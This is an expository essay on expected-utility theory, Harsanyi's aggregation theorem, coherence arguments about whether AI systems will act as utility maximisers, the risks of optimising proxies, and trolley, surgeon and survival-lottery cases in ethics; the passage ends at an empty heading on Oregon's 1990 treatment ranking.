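# Utility maximisation as a guide to action: repugnant conclusions and the risks of optimising a numerical proxy

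## What a utility function is and how it guides action

A utility function assigns a number to each world state, with higher numbers for better states. A world state is a complete description of how things are, or would be after an action. In principle, someone with a utility function can decide how to act by working out which state each available action would lead to and choosing the action whose state has the highest number. Often an action could lead to any of several states, so they compare expected utilities instead. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

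The idea developed in both ethics and decision theory, the study of rational choice. In ethics, Gottfried Leibniz was perhaps the first to hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being, and Jeremy Bentham made this doctrine, utilitarianism, widely known (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*). In decision theory, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 worked out how to measure the strength of a single person's preferences. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi connected the two fields with a theorem that leads from decision theory toward utilitarianism.

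Some critics of utility maximisation accept that the number being maximised is the right one but reject the choices that would maximise it. Others doubt the number itself, because what people optimise in practice is usually a stand-in for what they care about, and they optimise it with an incomplete picture of the world. Judging either objection requires knowing what the numbers mean and where they come from.

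### From a ranking to a number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks three holidays, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. A utility function can represent her ranking by assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff. The numbers 1, 2 and 10 would work equally well, as would 1, 9 and 10, because Cardiff's number only has to be higher than Bangkok's, and Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's. Decision theorists call this kind of utility function *ordinal* because it represents only the order of her preferences.

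For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the person's ranking is complete and transitive. The ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A.

A ranking is enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but not when chance is involved. Suppose the traveller can either have Bangkok for sure or toss a coin between Amsterdam and Cardiff. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are assigned 1, 2 and 10, the coin toss averages 5.5, which is higher than Bangkok's 2. If they are assigned 1, 9 and 10, the average is still 5.5, but Bangkok's 9 is now higher. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking, so she can't decide from the ranking alone. She also needs to know how much she prefers Bangkok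 to Amsterdam, compared with how much she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok.

Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used gambles to measure that distance. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for sure and a lottery whose only prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok gets 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A different traveller, who was indifferent at a chance of 1/10, would give Bangkok 1/10. The scale has no fixed maximum. If a traveller values Cardiff for sure as much as an even chance of Dakar or Amsterdam, Dakar gets 2.

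The zero point and the unit remain a matter of choice, much as they do for temperature. If she puts Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be 4. In general, if $u$ represents her preferences in this stronger sense, then so does

$$u' = a \cdot u + b$$

for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and no other function does. Decision theorists call such a function *cardinal*. Her utilities can now be averaged over chances.

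A traveller cannot add her utilities to someone else's, because the numbers show only the spacing within each person's scale, not how the two scales compare. Two travellers might both assign 0, 3/4 and 1 to the three cities, even though the holidays range from torment to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to somewhat less bad for the other.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

That measurement took for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences among gambles:

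- **Completeness.** She can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that yields B with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields A with the same probability and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

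According to the theorem, a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that, of any two gambles, she ranks higher the one with the higher expected utility. For a gamble $L$ with outcomes $O_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, that quantity is

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k).$$

The function is unique once its zero and unit are chosen. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives proofs of its existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a system that checks each step by computer. The serious disputes are about the axioms rather than the mathematics.

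To see how the function guides a choice, suppose the first traveller, whose utility for Bangkok is 3/4, can pick one of two gambles. The first offers an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. The second offers an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam.

$$EU(\text{first}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

$$EU(\text{second}) = 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.6$$

She should take the second gamble, even though it gives her no chance of her favourite city. Rescaling her utilities to 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff doesn't change this, since the expected utilities become 3 and 3.4. For the other traveller, whose utility for Bangkok is 0.1 on the original scale, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.08. That traveller should take the first gamble, although both travellers rank the cities in the same order.

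The continuity axiom sounds odd when one of the outcomes is death, because many people feel that no chance of dying, however small, is worth $10. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries some chance of death. This suggests that the feeling doesn't accurately reflect how they weigh small risks.

Independence faces more serious objections. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1953, and the figures here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version. One ticket is drawn from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people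 now prefer the $2,500 option. But the second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, and by independence a change common to both options should make no difference. If the utility of $0 is set at zero, the first preference implies that $0.34\,u(2400)$ is greater than $0.33\,u(2500)$ and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both preferences.

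One response is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, so perhaps it is worse than merely winning nothing. But the more detail these descriptions may include, the fewer preferences the axioms rule out. Another response is to change the theory, as the philosopher Lara Buchak has done with a version that represents a person's attitude to risk separately from their utilities. Neither response has settled the matter.

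The theorem does not specify what to value. A miser, a saint and someone who cares only about how many medieval churches are still standing can all satisfy the axioms. The utility function can also depend on more than consequences in the ordinary sense, since "I told a lie" can be part of the description of an outcome. The axioms do not refer to other people's welfare, let alone a sum of it, so it takes a separate argument to get from expected-utility maximisation to utilitarianism.

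### From one person to a sum over people

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, with zero marking a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Aggregation combines the gains and losses of different people into one figure. Utilitarians long assumed that this meant adding them up, and Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 supplied an argument for doing so.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem starts from a settled list of whose interests count, which *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* suggests might be all humans or all sentient beings. It makes three assumptions about prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes, as a lottery does. The first is that what is better or worse *for each person* satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and the second is that what is better or worse *overall* does too. The third, which economists call Ex-Ante Pareto,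 is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that overall value is a sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show why utilities are added. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a coconut has utility 0 and a banana has utility 1. On the overall scale, a coconut each scores 0 and a banana each scores 1. What is the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

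Compare two prospects, each decided by a coin. Under the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. Under the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. From Ann's side the two are identical, an even chance of an apple or a coconut. From Bob's side they are identical too. By Ex-Ante Pareto they are therefore equally good overall, and so, writing $V$ for overall value and listing Ann's fruit first,

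$$0.5\,V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5\,V(\text{apple, coconut}) + 0.5\,V(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

Multiplying both sides by two shows that the value of both people getting their fruit is the sum of the values of each getting it alone. Ex-Ante Pareto also ties each term in this sum to one person's own utility scale. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, she is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so $V(\text{apple, coconut})$ must be 0.6 times $V(\text{banana, coconut})$, which is Ann's weight. If Ann and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.4, then the apple and the strawberry together are worth $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

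This is a weighted sum of utilities, whereas total utilitarianism is the view that one state is better than another if the sum of everyone's *welfare* in it is greater. Moving from one to the other takes several steps. The theorem does not fix the weights. To make them equal, we add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This principle assumes that we can compare welfare between people, which was not possible with the holiday scales.

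Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism only if utility rises in a straight line with welfare, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose utility were the square root of welfare, and ten units of welfare were divided between two people. Their utilities would add up to about 4.47 if each had five units, but only about 3.16 if one had all ten, so adding up utilities would favour the equal outcome. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism because it gives more weight to gains for the worse off. It fits Harsanyi's assumptions as well as utilitarianism does.

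Gustafsson and Kowalczyk grant Sen's point but argue that the theorem still links the utilitarian sum to attitudes towards risk. The straight line corresponds to neutrality about risk in one's own welfare: a moderate amount for sure is exactly as good as an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. The square root corresponds to preferring the sure amount. So whoever accepts the premises and wants the utilitarian sum has to accept the double-or-nothing gamble as fair, which the philosopher John Broome, otherwise a champion of Harsanyi's work, thinks implausible at first sight. One way out is to deny that welfare had definite quantities before anyone measured it with gambles. One may then *define* equal steps of welfare as equal steps of utility, which makes the line straight by definition. That seems a serious drawback, since the sum then rests partly on a stipulation.

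Ann and Bob exist in every outcome under comparison, but total utilitarianism also ranks states that contain different numbers of people. Ex-Ante Pareto does not support these rankings, because it compares how good prospects are for the same individuals. Extending the sum to people who exist in only one of two states requires a further assumption.

### The sure-loss argument and its limits

The main argument that preferences should obey the axioms concerns trades. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she holds A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a penny, and she accepts because she prefers C. He then offers B for C and a penny, and A for B and a penny. She accepts both offers and ends up holding A again, three pence poorer. The trader can repeat this as often as he likes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, examines whether arguments of this type can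 support the whole of expected utility theory. In each argument, a person who violates some axiom ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices were coming.

Writers on AI safety have used this reasoning to predict that capable future machines will avoid sure losses, therefore satisfy the axioms, and therefore behave as expected-utility maximisers. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) identifies problems at three points in the argument.

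First, nobody has produced a sure-loss argument for continuity. The closest case is a person who will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some dreadful outcome, and the same penny however small the risk becomes. She never faces a guaranteed loss, though one may think her foolish. Second, complete immunity may not be worth the effort. A loss that no one is in a position to inflict does no harm, and most real exploitation works by fraud, threats or superior knowledge, which coherent preferences don't protect against. Firms survive in harsh competition even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the cycle above: with three members, two may prefer X to Y, two Y to Z, and two Z to X.

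Bales's third and most fundamental point is that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back seems to have been exploited. But she may value a banana at noon above an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock above a banana at one, and an apple at two above a carrot at two, in which case each trade got her what she wanted. Saying that a system maximises expected utility is therefore informative only if we have independent information about which utility functions are likely. Bales ends with a weaker claim, that pressure toward competence will push systems some way toward expected-utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is a real danger.

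A separate dispute concerns completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that sure-loss arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. Suppose a woman has job offers in Paris and Rome, and can neither rank them nor call them equal. She gives up Paris for Rome, which goes against no preference of hers. Then she is offered Paris again at slightly lower pay. She cannot rank that against Rome either, so she might accept and end up with a plainly worse version of what she had. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy she keeps the Rome offer, and she never has to act against a preference or rank Paris against Rome.

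An observer might answer that she now behaves just like someone who ranks Rome at least as high as Paris. Whether that counts as a ranking depends on what preferences are. Something close to completeness returns if they are patterns of choice, but not if they are judgements about what is better. Bales, who wants to predict behaviour and treats preferences as dispositions to choose, suspects that the sure-loss argument for completeness succeeds, so he disagrees with Thornley on this point.

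Even if he is right, the argument applies only to trades an agent will plausibly face. A fund manager can rank every portfolio on offer, so that nobody can drain the fund, and still have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty. Avoiding losses in practice does not require a total order, which ranks every pair of world states. A partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, may be enough.

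### Standard, procedure, proxy and world model

"Maximise expected utility" can be a standard for judging acts or a procedure for choosing them. As a standard, it counts the act with the highest expected utility as the best one, however the person chose it. As a procedure, it requires her to list the outcomes, estimate their probabilities and calculate each act's expected utility. The *Decision Theory* entry on Encyclopedia.com treats it as a standard, on which rational people act *as if* they maximise expected utility, even if they have never heard of it. The distinction matters in practice because the full calculation, given a detailed enough description of the world, is beyond any computer, as Bales notes. A real decision-maker therefore has to simplify or approximate. Someone who never drives after drinking probably does better, by the standard, than someone who works out the odds each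 evening.

The distinction separates two kinds of objection. One is that a maximiser would miscalculate or spend too long calculating, which is a fault in the procedure that a good rule of thumb may fix. The other is that the state with the highest number would be terrible, which better calculation can't fix. The more literally a person or a machine searches for the highest-scoring act, the more directly any fault in the number, or in the predictions behind it, affects what they do.

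Faults in the number usually come from using a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. Suppose a man who wants to get fitter buys a step counter and aims for ten thousand steps a day. For a while, the count and his fitness rise together. But the count also rises when he shakes his wrist in front of the television, and he may end up doing that if he cares enough about the number. The true utility of a state is its value by the standard the proxy was meant to stand for, which in this case is fitness.

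The predictions come from a world model, the decision-maker's picture of what exists and what its actions will cause. An error in that model can lead to a bad choice even when the goal is sound and the options are compared correctly by that goal. For example, a driver who wants to arrive early may choose a slower route because she is using last year's map, which shows a bridge that closed in the spring.

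Expected utility theory has no built-in remedy for that sort of mistake, because it sums over a list of possible states that the decision-maker draws up. A mountaineer can use weather records to estimate the probability of a storm. If she suspects that she has overlooked some other danger, she can set aside some probability for it and guess how bad it would be. If that never occurs to her, she leaves the danger out of the sum, and the result looks just as exact.

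## Killing one patient to save five

Suppose the number is the right one and the person relying on it predicts perfectly. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. She asks him for his organs and he declines. If she takes them anyway, he will die and all five patients will live. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, presents this case and reports that everyone she has asked thinks the surgeon must not operate. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, had already asked why we do not feel justified in killing people to obtain spare parts for others.

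By contrast, a utility function that counts survivors ranks killing the one patient above letting the five die. Each of the six people adds 1 if they live and 0 if they die, and everything else, including their ages, prospects and families' grief, is assumed to be equal.

$$U(\text{operate}) = 5 \times 1 + 0 = 5$$

$$U(\text{refrain}) = 5 \times 0 + 1 = 1$$

This result depends on two claims. The first, aggregation, is that the five patients' gains, taken together, outweigh the young man's loss. The second is that an act is right if it leads to the best available state, however it gets there. (Course notes from Pomona College similarly divide utilitarianism into an account of what is good and a maximising account of what is right.) Someone who rejects aggregation can agree that each death is terrible for the person who dies and still deny that five deaths outweigh one. It is also possible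 to accept aggregation, and agree that five survivors make a better state than one, but deny that the surgeon may bring that state about by killing.

Foot describes a case that separates the two steps. A doctor is about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug, which he needs to survive, when five more patients arrive who could each live on a fifth of it. Foot thinks we would give the drug to the five, with regret. The sum is again five against one, but nobody is killed for his organs. If most people accept the sum here, their objection to the surgeon probably lies in the second step. Still, some philosophers reject the first step too, and the drug case makes adding seem less objectionable than it is, because everyone in it stands to lose the same thing, their life.

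### Adding across people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more welfare out of any resource than anyone else. Suppose an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of welfare and gives the monster 100. If five people and the monster share six apples equally, total welfare is 105. If the monster takes all six, it is 600. If the five people each have 50 units of welfare ahead of them, and the monster would gain 1,000 by eating them, then eating them raises the total by 750. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five because it raises total welfare would, by the same reasoning, have to let the monster eat the five people.

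The example would work with any gain above 250, so the life in it needn't be so much better than a very good human one. This matters because one may doubt that anybody can imagine such a life, and so distrust the horrified reaction. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggested in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some digital minds might one day turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans do.

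John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and then Nozick traced results like these to a neglect of the separateness of persons. A woman may sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. The utilitarian reasons the same way about a whole society, but the young man in the clinic gets nothing in return for his organs. There is no larger being who loses one heart and gains another. Mack, who examines both men's replies to utilitarianism, holds that the separateness of persons has important implications for how people may treat one another.

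A utilitarian can answer that adding up people's welfare does not assume they form a single larger being. Harsanyi's theorem starts from what is better for Ann and for Bob, each taken separately, and derives the sum from there. The objection may also rule out too much. The patient who loses the scarce drug gets nothing back either, so if every uncompensated loss were forbidden, the doctor could not divide the dose among the five. Anyone who presses the objection therefore needs a more specific claim, such as that numbers never count, or that some things may not be done to a person whatever the numbers.

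John Taurek says in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that he would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. In his example, which Lawlor describes in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* and which is close to Foot's, a man called David needs all of a drug and five others need a fifth each. Otsuka explains in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000) that, on Taurek's reasoning, we treat David with the same respect as the others only if we give him the same chance, and a policy of saving the greater number gives him none. The coin gives everyone a chance of one half, but it lowers the expected number of survivors from five to three.

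The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a milder complaint in a reply printed directly after Foot's essay. She argued that if the doctor uses the whole dose on one patient, none of the other five can claim that the doctor wronged him. Each could have complained if the drug had been wasted, but it went to someone who needed it. Anscombe accepted that "they are more" is a perfectly good reason for helping the five, but denied that a doctor who doesn't act for that reason acts badly.

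Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines Taurek's arguments one at a time. In one, David owns a drug that could save either him or five others, and surely he may keep it for himself. Taurek reasons that anyone else in a position to choose may then also save David rather than the five, so nobody has a duty to save the five. Parfit replies that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that he has it because his own life is at stake. A stranger who would lose nothing either way has no such permission. Hardly anyone will accept another implication of Taurek's reasoning, that we need not save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm, since the second stranger might be permitted to save his own arm.

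Taurek also claims that suffering does not add up, because when fifty people each have a mild headache, nobody has a migraine. Parfit agrees that nobody feels the total but denies that this matters. A man might decide that fifty minor headaches, spread over years, would be worse for him than a single migraine, although he never has them all at once. He understands what "more suffering" means in that case, and the phrase means the same when fifty people have one headache each.

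That seems right, and it answers the charge that adding harms together is nonsense. It does not show that enough small harms always outweigh a large one. That question became practical in 1990, when Oregon ranked medical treatments. Parfit suggests that when we side with one person who faces a much greater harm, we may be giving priority to whoever would be worst off. Suppose we could save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save any number of blind people from arthritis. If we are less inclined to prevent the single greater harm here, that is because the blind people would end up just as badly off, with both conditions. This kind of priority does not protect the young man in the clinic, because his death would be no worse than any of the other five. His protection has to come from the second step.

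### The trolley cases

Foot's essay also describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. She thinks we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and Thomson found that everyone she asked agreed that he may. The numbers are the same as in the surgeon's case, and here the driver himself kills the one man. A plain ban on killing therefore doesn't match what people think.

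Under the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers use, one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it. The driver doesn't aim at the workman's death. If the workman survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him. The surgeon, by contrast, has to kill his patient to get the organs. Foot once found this conclusive but came to reject it. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a patient who can't be moved. His death would be only a side effect, yet the hospital may not go ahead. Foot proposed instead that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver has to injure either five people or one, so he should do the least injury he can. The surgeon can avoid injuring anyone by failing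 to help the five, and the stricter duty requires him to do that.

Thomson changed the case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch that will turn the trolley. If the passer-by leaves the switch alone, he kills nobody and only lets five men die. On Foot's principle he should not turn the trolley, but Thomson thinks he may.

Perhaps the surgeon's fault is that she *uses* the young man. A simple test for using someone is whether the plan would still work if the victim vanished just beforehand. The passer-by's plan would still work, but the surgeon's would not. Thomson thinks this test is too simple. If the side track looped back to the main one, the trolley would reach the five from behind unless the body of a very heavy workman stopped it, so the passer-by would need the workman to be there. Thomson thinks the passer-by may still turn the trolley, because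 she can't believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference.

According to a talk for the Oxford Philosophical Society, Thomson favours the idea that one may divert an existing danger from five people to one but may not create a new danger to free five from a different one. This idea fits the switch and surgeon cases, but it fits less neatly with a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. The speaker thinks one could argue that the principle permits the push, since the same trolley would kill the man, though he doubts that Thomson would agree.

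Thomson's "everybody" refers only to the people she asked. In a survey across 42 countries, published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that the sacrifice was more widely accepted at the switch than on the footbridge. A survey can show how common a reaction is, but not whether it tracks something that matters, and fifty years of cases have not produced an agreed principle that sorts them. A function that counts only survivors treats the driver, the passer-by, the footbridge and the surgeon as the same problem and favours saving the five in each case.

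### Side effects and the survival lottery

Many utilitarians first reply that the surgeon's calculation leaves out the public's reaction. People would hear of the killing, and some would stay away from hospitals. If five of them died as a result, the operation would cause one more death than it prevented. This is a very good reason for any actual hospital not to kill patients, but it fails once we stipulate that nobody will ever find out. It also makes the wrong depend on the killing being discovered, when most people who object to the operation would object even if it stayed secret.

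In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagines a version without secrecy. Two dying patients, one needing a heart and the other lungs, propose that everyone be given a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more people and no organs have become available naturally, a computer would draw a suitable donor at random, and doctors would kill that person. No doctor would choose the victim, and everyone would know the rule in advance.

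In a town of 1,000 people, ten die each year because they need an organ transplant. If each donor can save two patients, a lottery that kills five residents for their organs would save all ten. A resident's yearly risk of dying from organ failure or the lottery would then be 0.5%, down from 1%. If everyone starts with the same risk, the lottery improves everyone's prospects, so Ex-Ante Pareto, which seemed harmless in the example of Ann and Bob sharing fruit, favours killing five people a year.

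Harris gives his two patients answers to most objections. They reply to the worry that people would live in fear by pointing out that the risk of being drawn could be smaller than the risk of dying on the roads, which most of us don't live in fear of. When told that the scheme treats individuals as interchangeable, they answer that they are individuals too, and ask why the donor's individuality deserves more respect than theirs. They also reject the claim that it is wrong to interfere with fate, because someone who could change the outcome and chooses not to has also decided it.

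The patients' argument is weaker on intention. J. G. Hanink, quoted in Harris (1978), objected that the patients cannot have the donor killed without seeking his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save them without seeking theirs. The original essay already has an answer, which is that the patients only want a couple of organs and would be delighted if the donor could manage without them. Foot had mocked this kind of answer eight years earlier. She imagined explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth, who blow him up with dynamite and explain that they only wanted him out of the way. She argued that some effects are too close to what one is doing to count as side effects, although she admitted that it is hard to say how close is too close. Harris concedes that his patients may have no answer to someone who relies only on the conviction that there is a morally relevant difference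 between killing the donor and letting the patients die.

In *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, Singer (1977) raises a different objection. He agrees with Harris on killing and letting die, and thinks voluntary membership would answer the charge of unfairness, but he worries about incentives. A member who likes rich food can eat himself into heart failure and receive a new heart from somebody healthier. People with damaged organs make poor donors, so the draw would fall mostly on those who had looked after themselves. Harris would exclude anyone who brought the illness on himself, but Singer replies that this rule would have to cover smoking, drink, sugar, eggs, careless driving and stressful jobs, since all of them can contribute to a member's need for an organ. Either the careless live at the expense of the careful and the town's health declines, or the authorities regulate nearly everything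 people do and create a black market in foods such as cake.

In the imaginary town, the lottery would raise the risk of death for a careful resident with a 0.2% risk of organ failure to 0.5%, so it would no longer be better for everyone. But it would increase total deaths only if carelessness more than doubled the demand for organs. If each donor could save four people, as Singer assumes is possible, demand would have to more than quadruple. His argument also doesn't apply to a lottery restricted to inherited disease, which people don't bring on themselves. I doubt that many opponents would drop their objection on learning that the patients' conditions were genetic. So Singer gives utilitarians a reason to reject the scheme as Harris describes it, but most people object for a different reason.

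Rule utilitarianism runs into the same difficulty. It holds that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. A rule allowing surgeons to harvest their visitors' organs would surely do badly, but the lottery is also a general rule, and whether it would do badly depends on facts about incentives and fear that could turn out either way. A surgeon might also know that breaking the best rule would do more good just this once. If the only reason to follow the rule is the good it does, it is hard to explain why she should follow it then. She could treat it as a sound procedure for fallible people, but the secret operation would still be the right act by the utilitarian standard.

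### Giving killing a low utility

So far the function has counted deaths and ignored how they came about. We could include the killing in the description of the state and give that state a very low number, which philosophers call consequentialising. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, describes a typical exchange. You object that a doctor would be violating a patient's rights, and your opponent replies that she can build rights into her theory of what makes a state good.

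Suppose each death subtracts 1 from the score and each killing subtracts a further 10, whoever commits it. Operating then scores −11 and refraining scores −5, so a surgeon who maximises the score must not operate.

Suppose instead that the five are healthy, and a gunman will murder them unless the surgeon kills the young man. If she refuses, there are five killings, for a score of −55. If she kills him, there is one, for a score of −11, so the function requires her to kill him. A harsher penalty for killing does not change this. If each killing subtracts $k$ in addition to the 1 for the death, refusing scores $-5(1+k)$ and killing him scores $-(1+k)$. Refusing scores lower for every positive $k$, and the gap grows as $k$ does.

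Making the penalty infinite does not help either. Five infinite losses are no greater than one, so the surgeon would be free to choose either, but the aim was to forbid her to kill. An infinite penalty also violates the continuity axiom, and in practice it would let the slightest chance of a killing override everything else. If we instead rank states by their number of killings and use other values only to break ties, a state with one killing still ranks as better than a state with five.

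Nozick called this sort of view a "utilitarianism of rights". He contrasted it with treating rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations. Foot had already pointed out that if it were our duty to minimise killings, a murderer known to keep his promises could make us kill an innocent person by threatening to kill two.

The surgeon's function has to give special weight to killings that she herself commits if it is to forbid her to kill even here. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow this. With a penalty of 10 on her own killings only, she scores −5 if she lets the gunman kill and −11 if she kills. But the gunman and everyone else then each need a different function. Brown compares a world where only you violate a right with one where only I do. I ought to choose the first and you ought to choose the second, but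 no single ranking can place each above the other.

Brown proves a more general result. He counts a moral theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right acts are always those leading to the best world available. A theory fits that definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Faced with the same set of worlds, everyone ought to choose the same ones.
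- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right.
- **Dominance.** If one world is right to choose and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one never becomes right while the other is still on offer.

Side constraints are incompatible with agent neutrality. A theory that forbids every violation of a right creates dilemmas when someone cannot avoid violating one right or another. The third condition excludes some theories that require less than the best. Suppose an act is right if it yields at least 80% of the highest total welfare available. If the available totals are 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold drops to 80 and 80 becomes right, even though 100 is still available.

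Not everybody accepts that constraints and consequentialism are incompatible in this way. Portmore accepts a ranking that varies with the agent and combines it with a Kantian theory of value, which he thinks accommodates constraints better than the side-constraint view does. *Agent-neutral deontology*, by Dougherty (2011), argues that a theory with constraints need not be agent-relative. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown, that agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints if it assesses states in a first-personal guise. Some of this disagreement is about a label, and Brown doubts that "consequentialism" has one correct definition. But his two worlds still rule out a single list of numbers for states of the world that everyone could maximise while respecting the constraint.

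Another of Thomson's variations raises a further problem, even for a function tailored to the surgeon. In this case, the five patients are dying because the surgeon poisoned them last autumn, hoping to inherit their money, and she has since repented. She will have killed five people if she lets them die, but only one if she cuts up the young man to save them. Thomson thinks it is clear that she still must not operate. The table gives the surgeon's scores for refusing and for killing in each case.

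| Case | Every killing costs 10 extra | Only her own killings cost 10 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Five patients are ill | refuse −5, kill −11 | refuse −5, kill −11 |
| A gunman will murder five | refuse −55, kill −11 | refuse −5, kill −11 |
| She poisoned the five earlier | refuse −55, kill −11 | refuse −55, kill −11 |

To get the last row right, the penalty has to apply to killings that the surgeon would commit by what she does *now*. With enough adjustments like this one, a utility function can probably be made to match any verdict on her case. But it then can't guide her, because whoever sets the numbers must already know that she must not operate.

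### Accepting the verdict

The remaining reply is that the surgeon should operate. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a writer, Sam Atis, who accepts this and objects only to stranger cases. The position is more reasonable than it sounds, because no real surgeon has known for certain that five transplants would work, that no other organs would turn up and that no one would find out. Our reactions come from a world in which people who think they have such knowledge are usually wrong. A utilitarian can therefore explain why the operation seems monstrous, and say that it is good for surgeons to react that way, without conceding that operating would be wrong in the case as described.

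Someone who accepts the verdict for this reason must also accept the monster's dinner and, if its incentives can be fixed, the lottery. The essay argues that stopping partway is harder than it looks, drawing on a 1996 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen. In any theory that can compare every pair of options and gives some weight to welfare, welfare added to one side either eventually outweighs everything on the other side or counts for less and less until further additions hardly count at all.

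Suppose that sparing the young man is worth as much as saving twenty lives. Then the surgeon may not kill him to save five patients, but she must kill him to save twenty-one. We could protect him against any number by setting the value of sparing him at 2 and counting the first life saved as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, so that the total never reaches 2. But then the twenty-first life counts for about a millionth as much as the first, and a rescue team that didn't have to kill anyone would have almost no reason to save twenty-one people rather than twenty.

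The essay favours giving up the assumption that every pair of options can be compared. A strict side constraint avoids the problem differently, because it is never weighed against other considerations, but it forbids the surgeon to kill one person even to save a million. Foot did not go that far. She expressly denied arguing that we may never injure one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil.

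## Oregon's 1990 ranking of medical treatments

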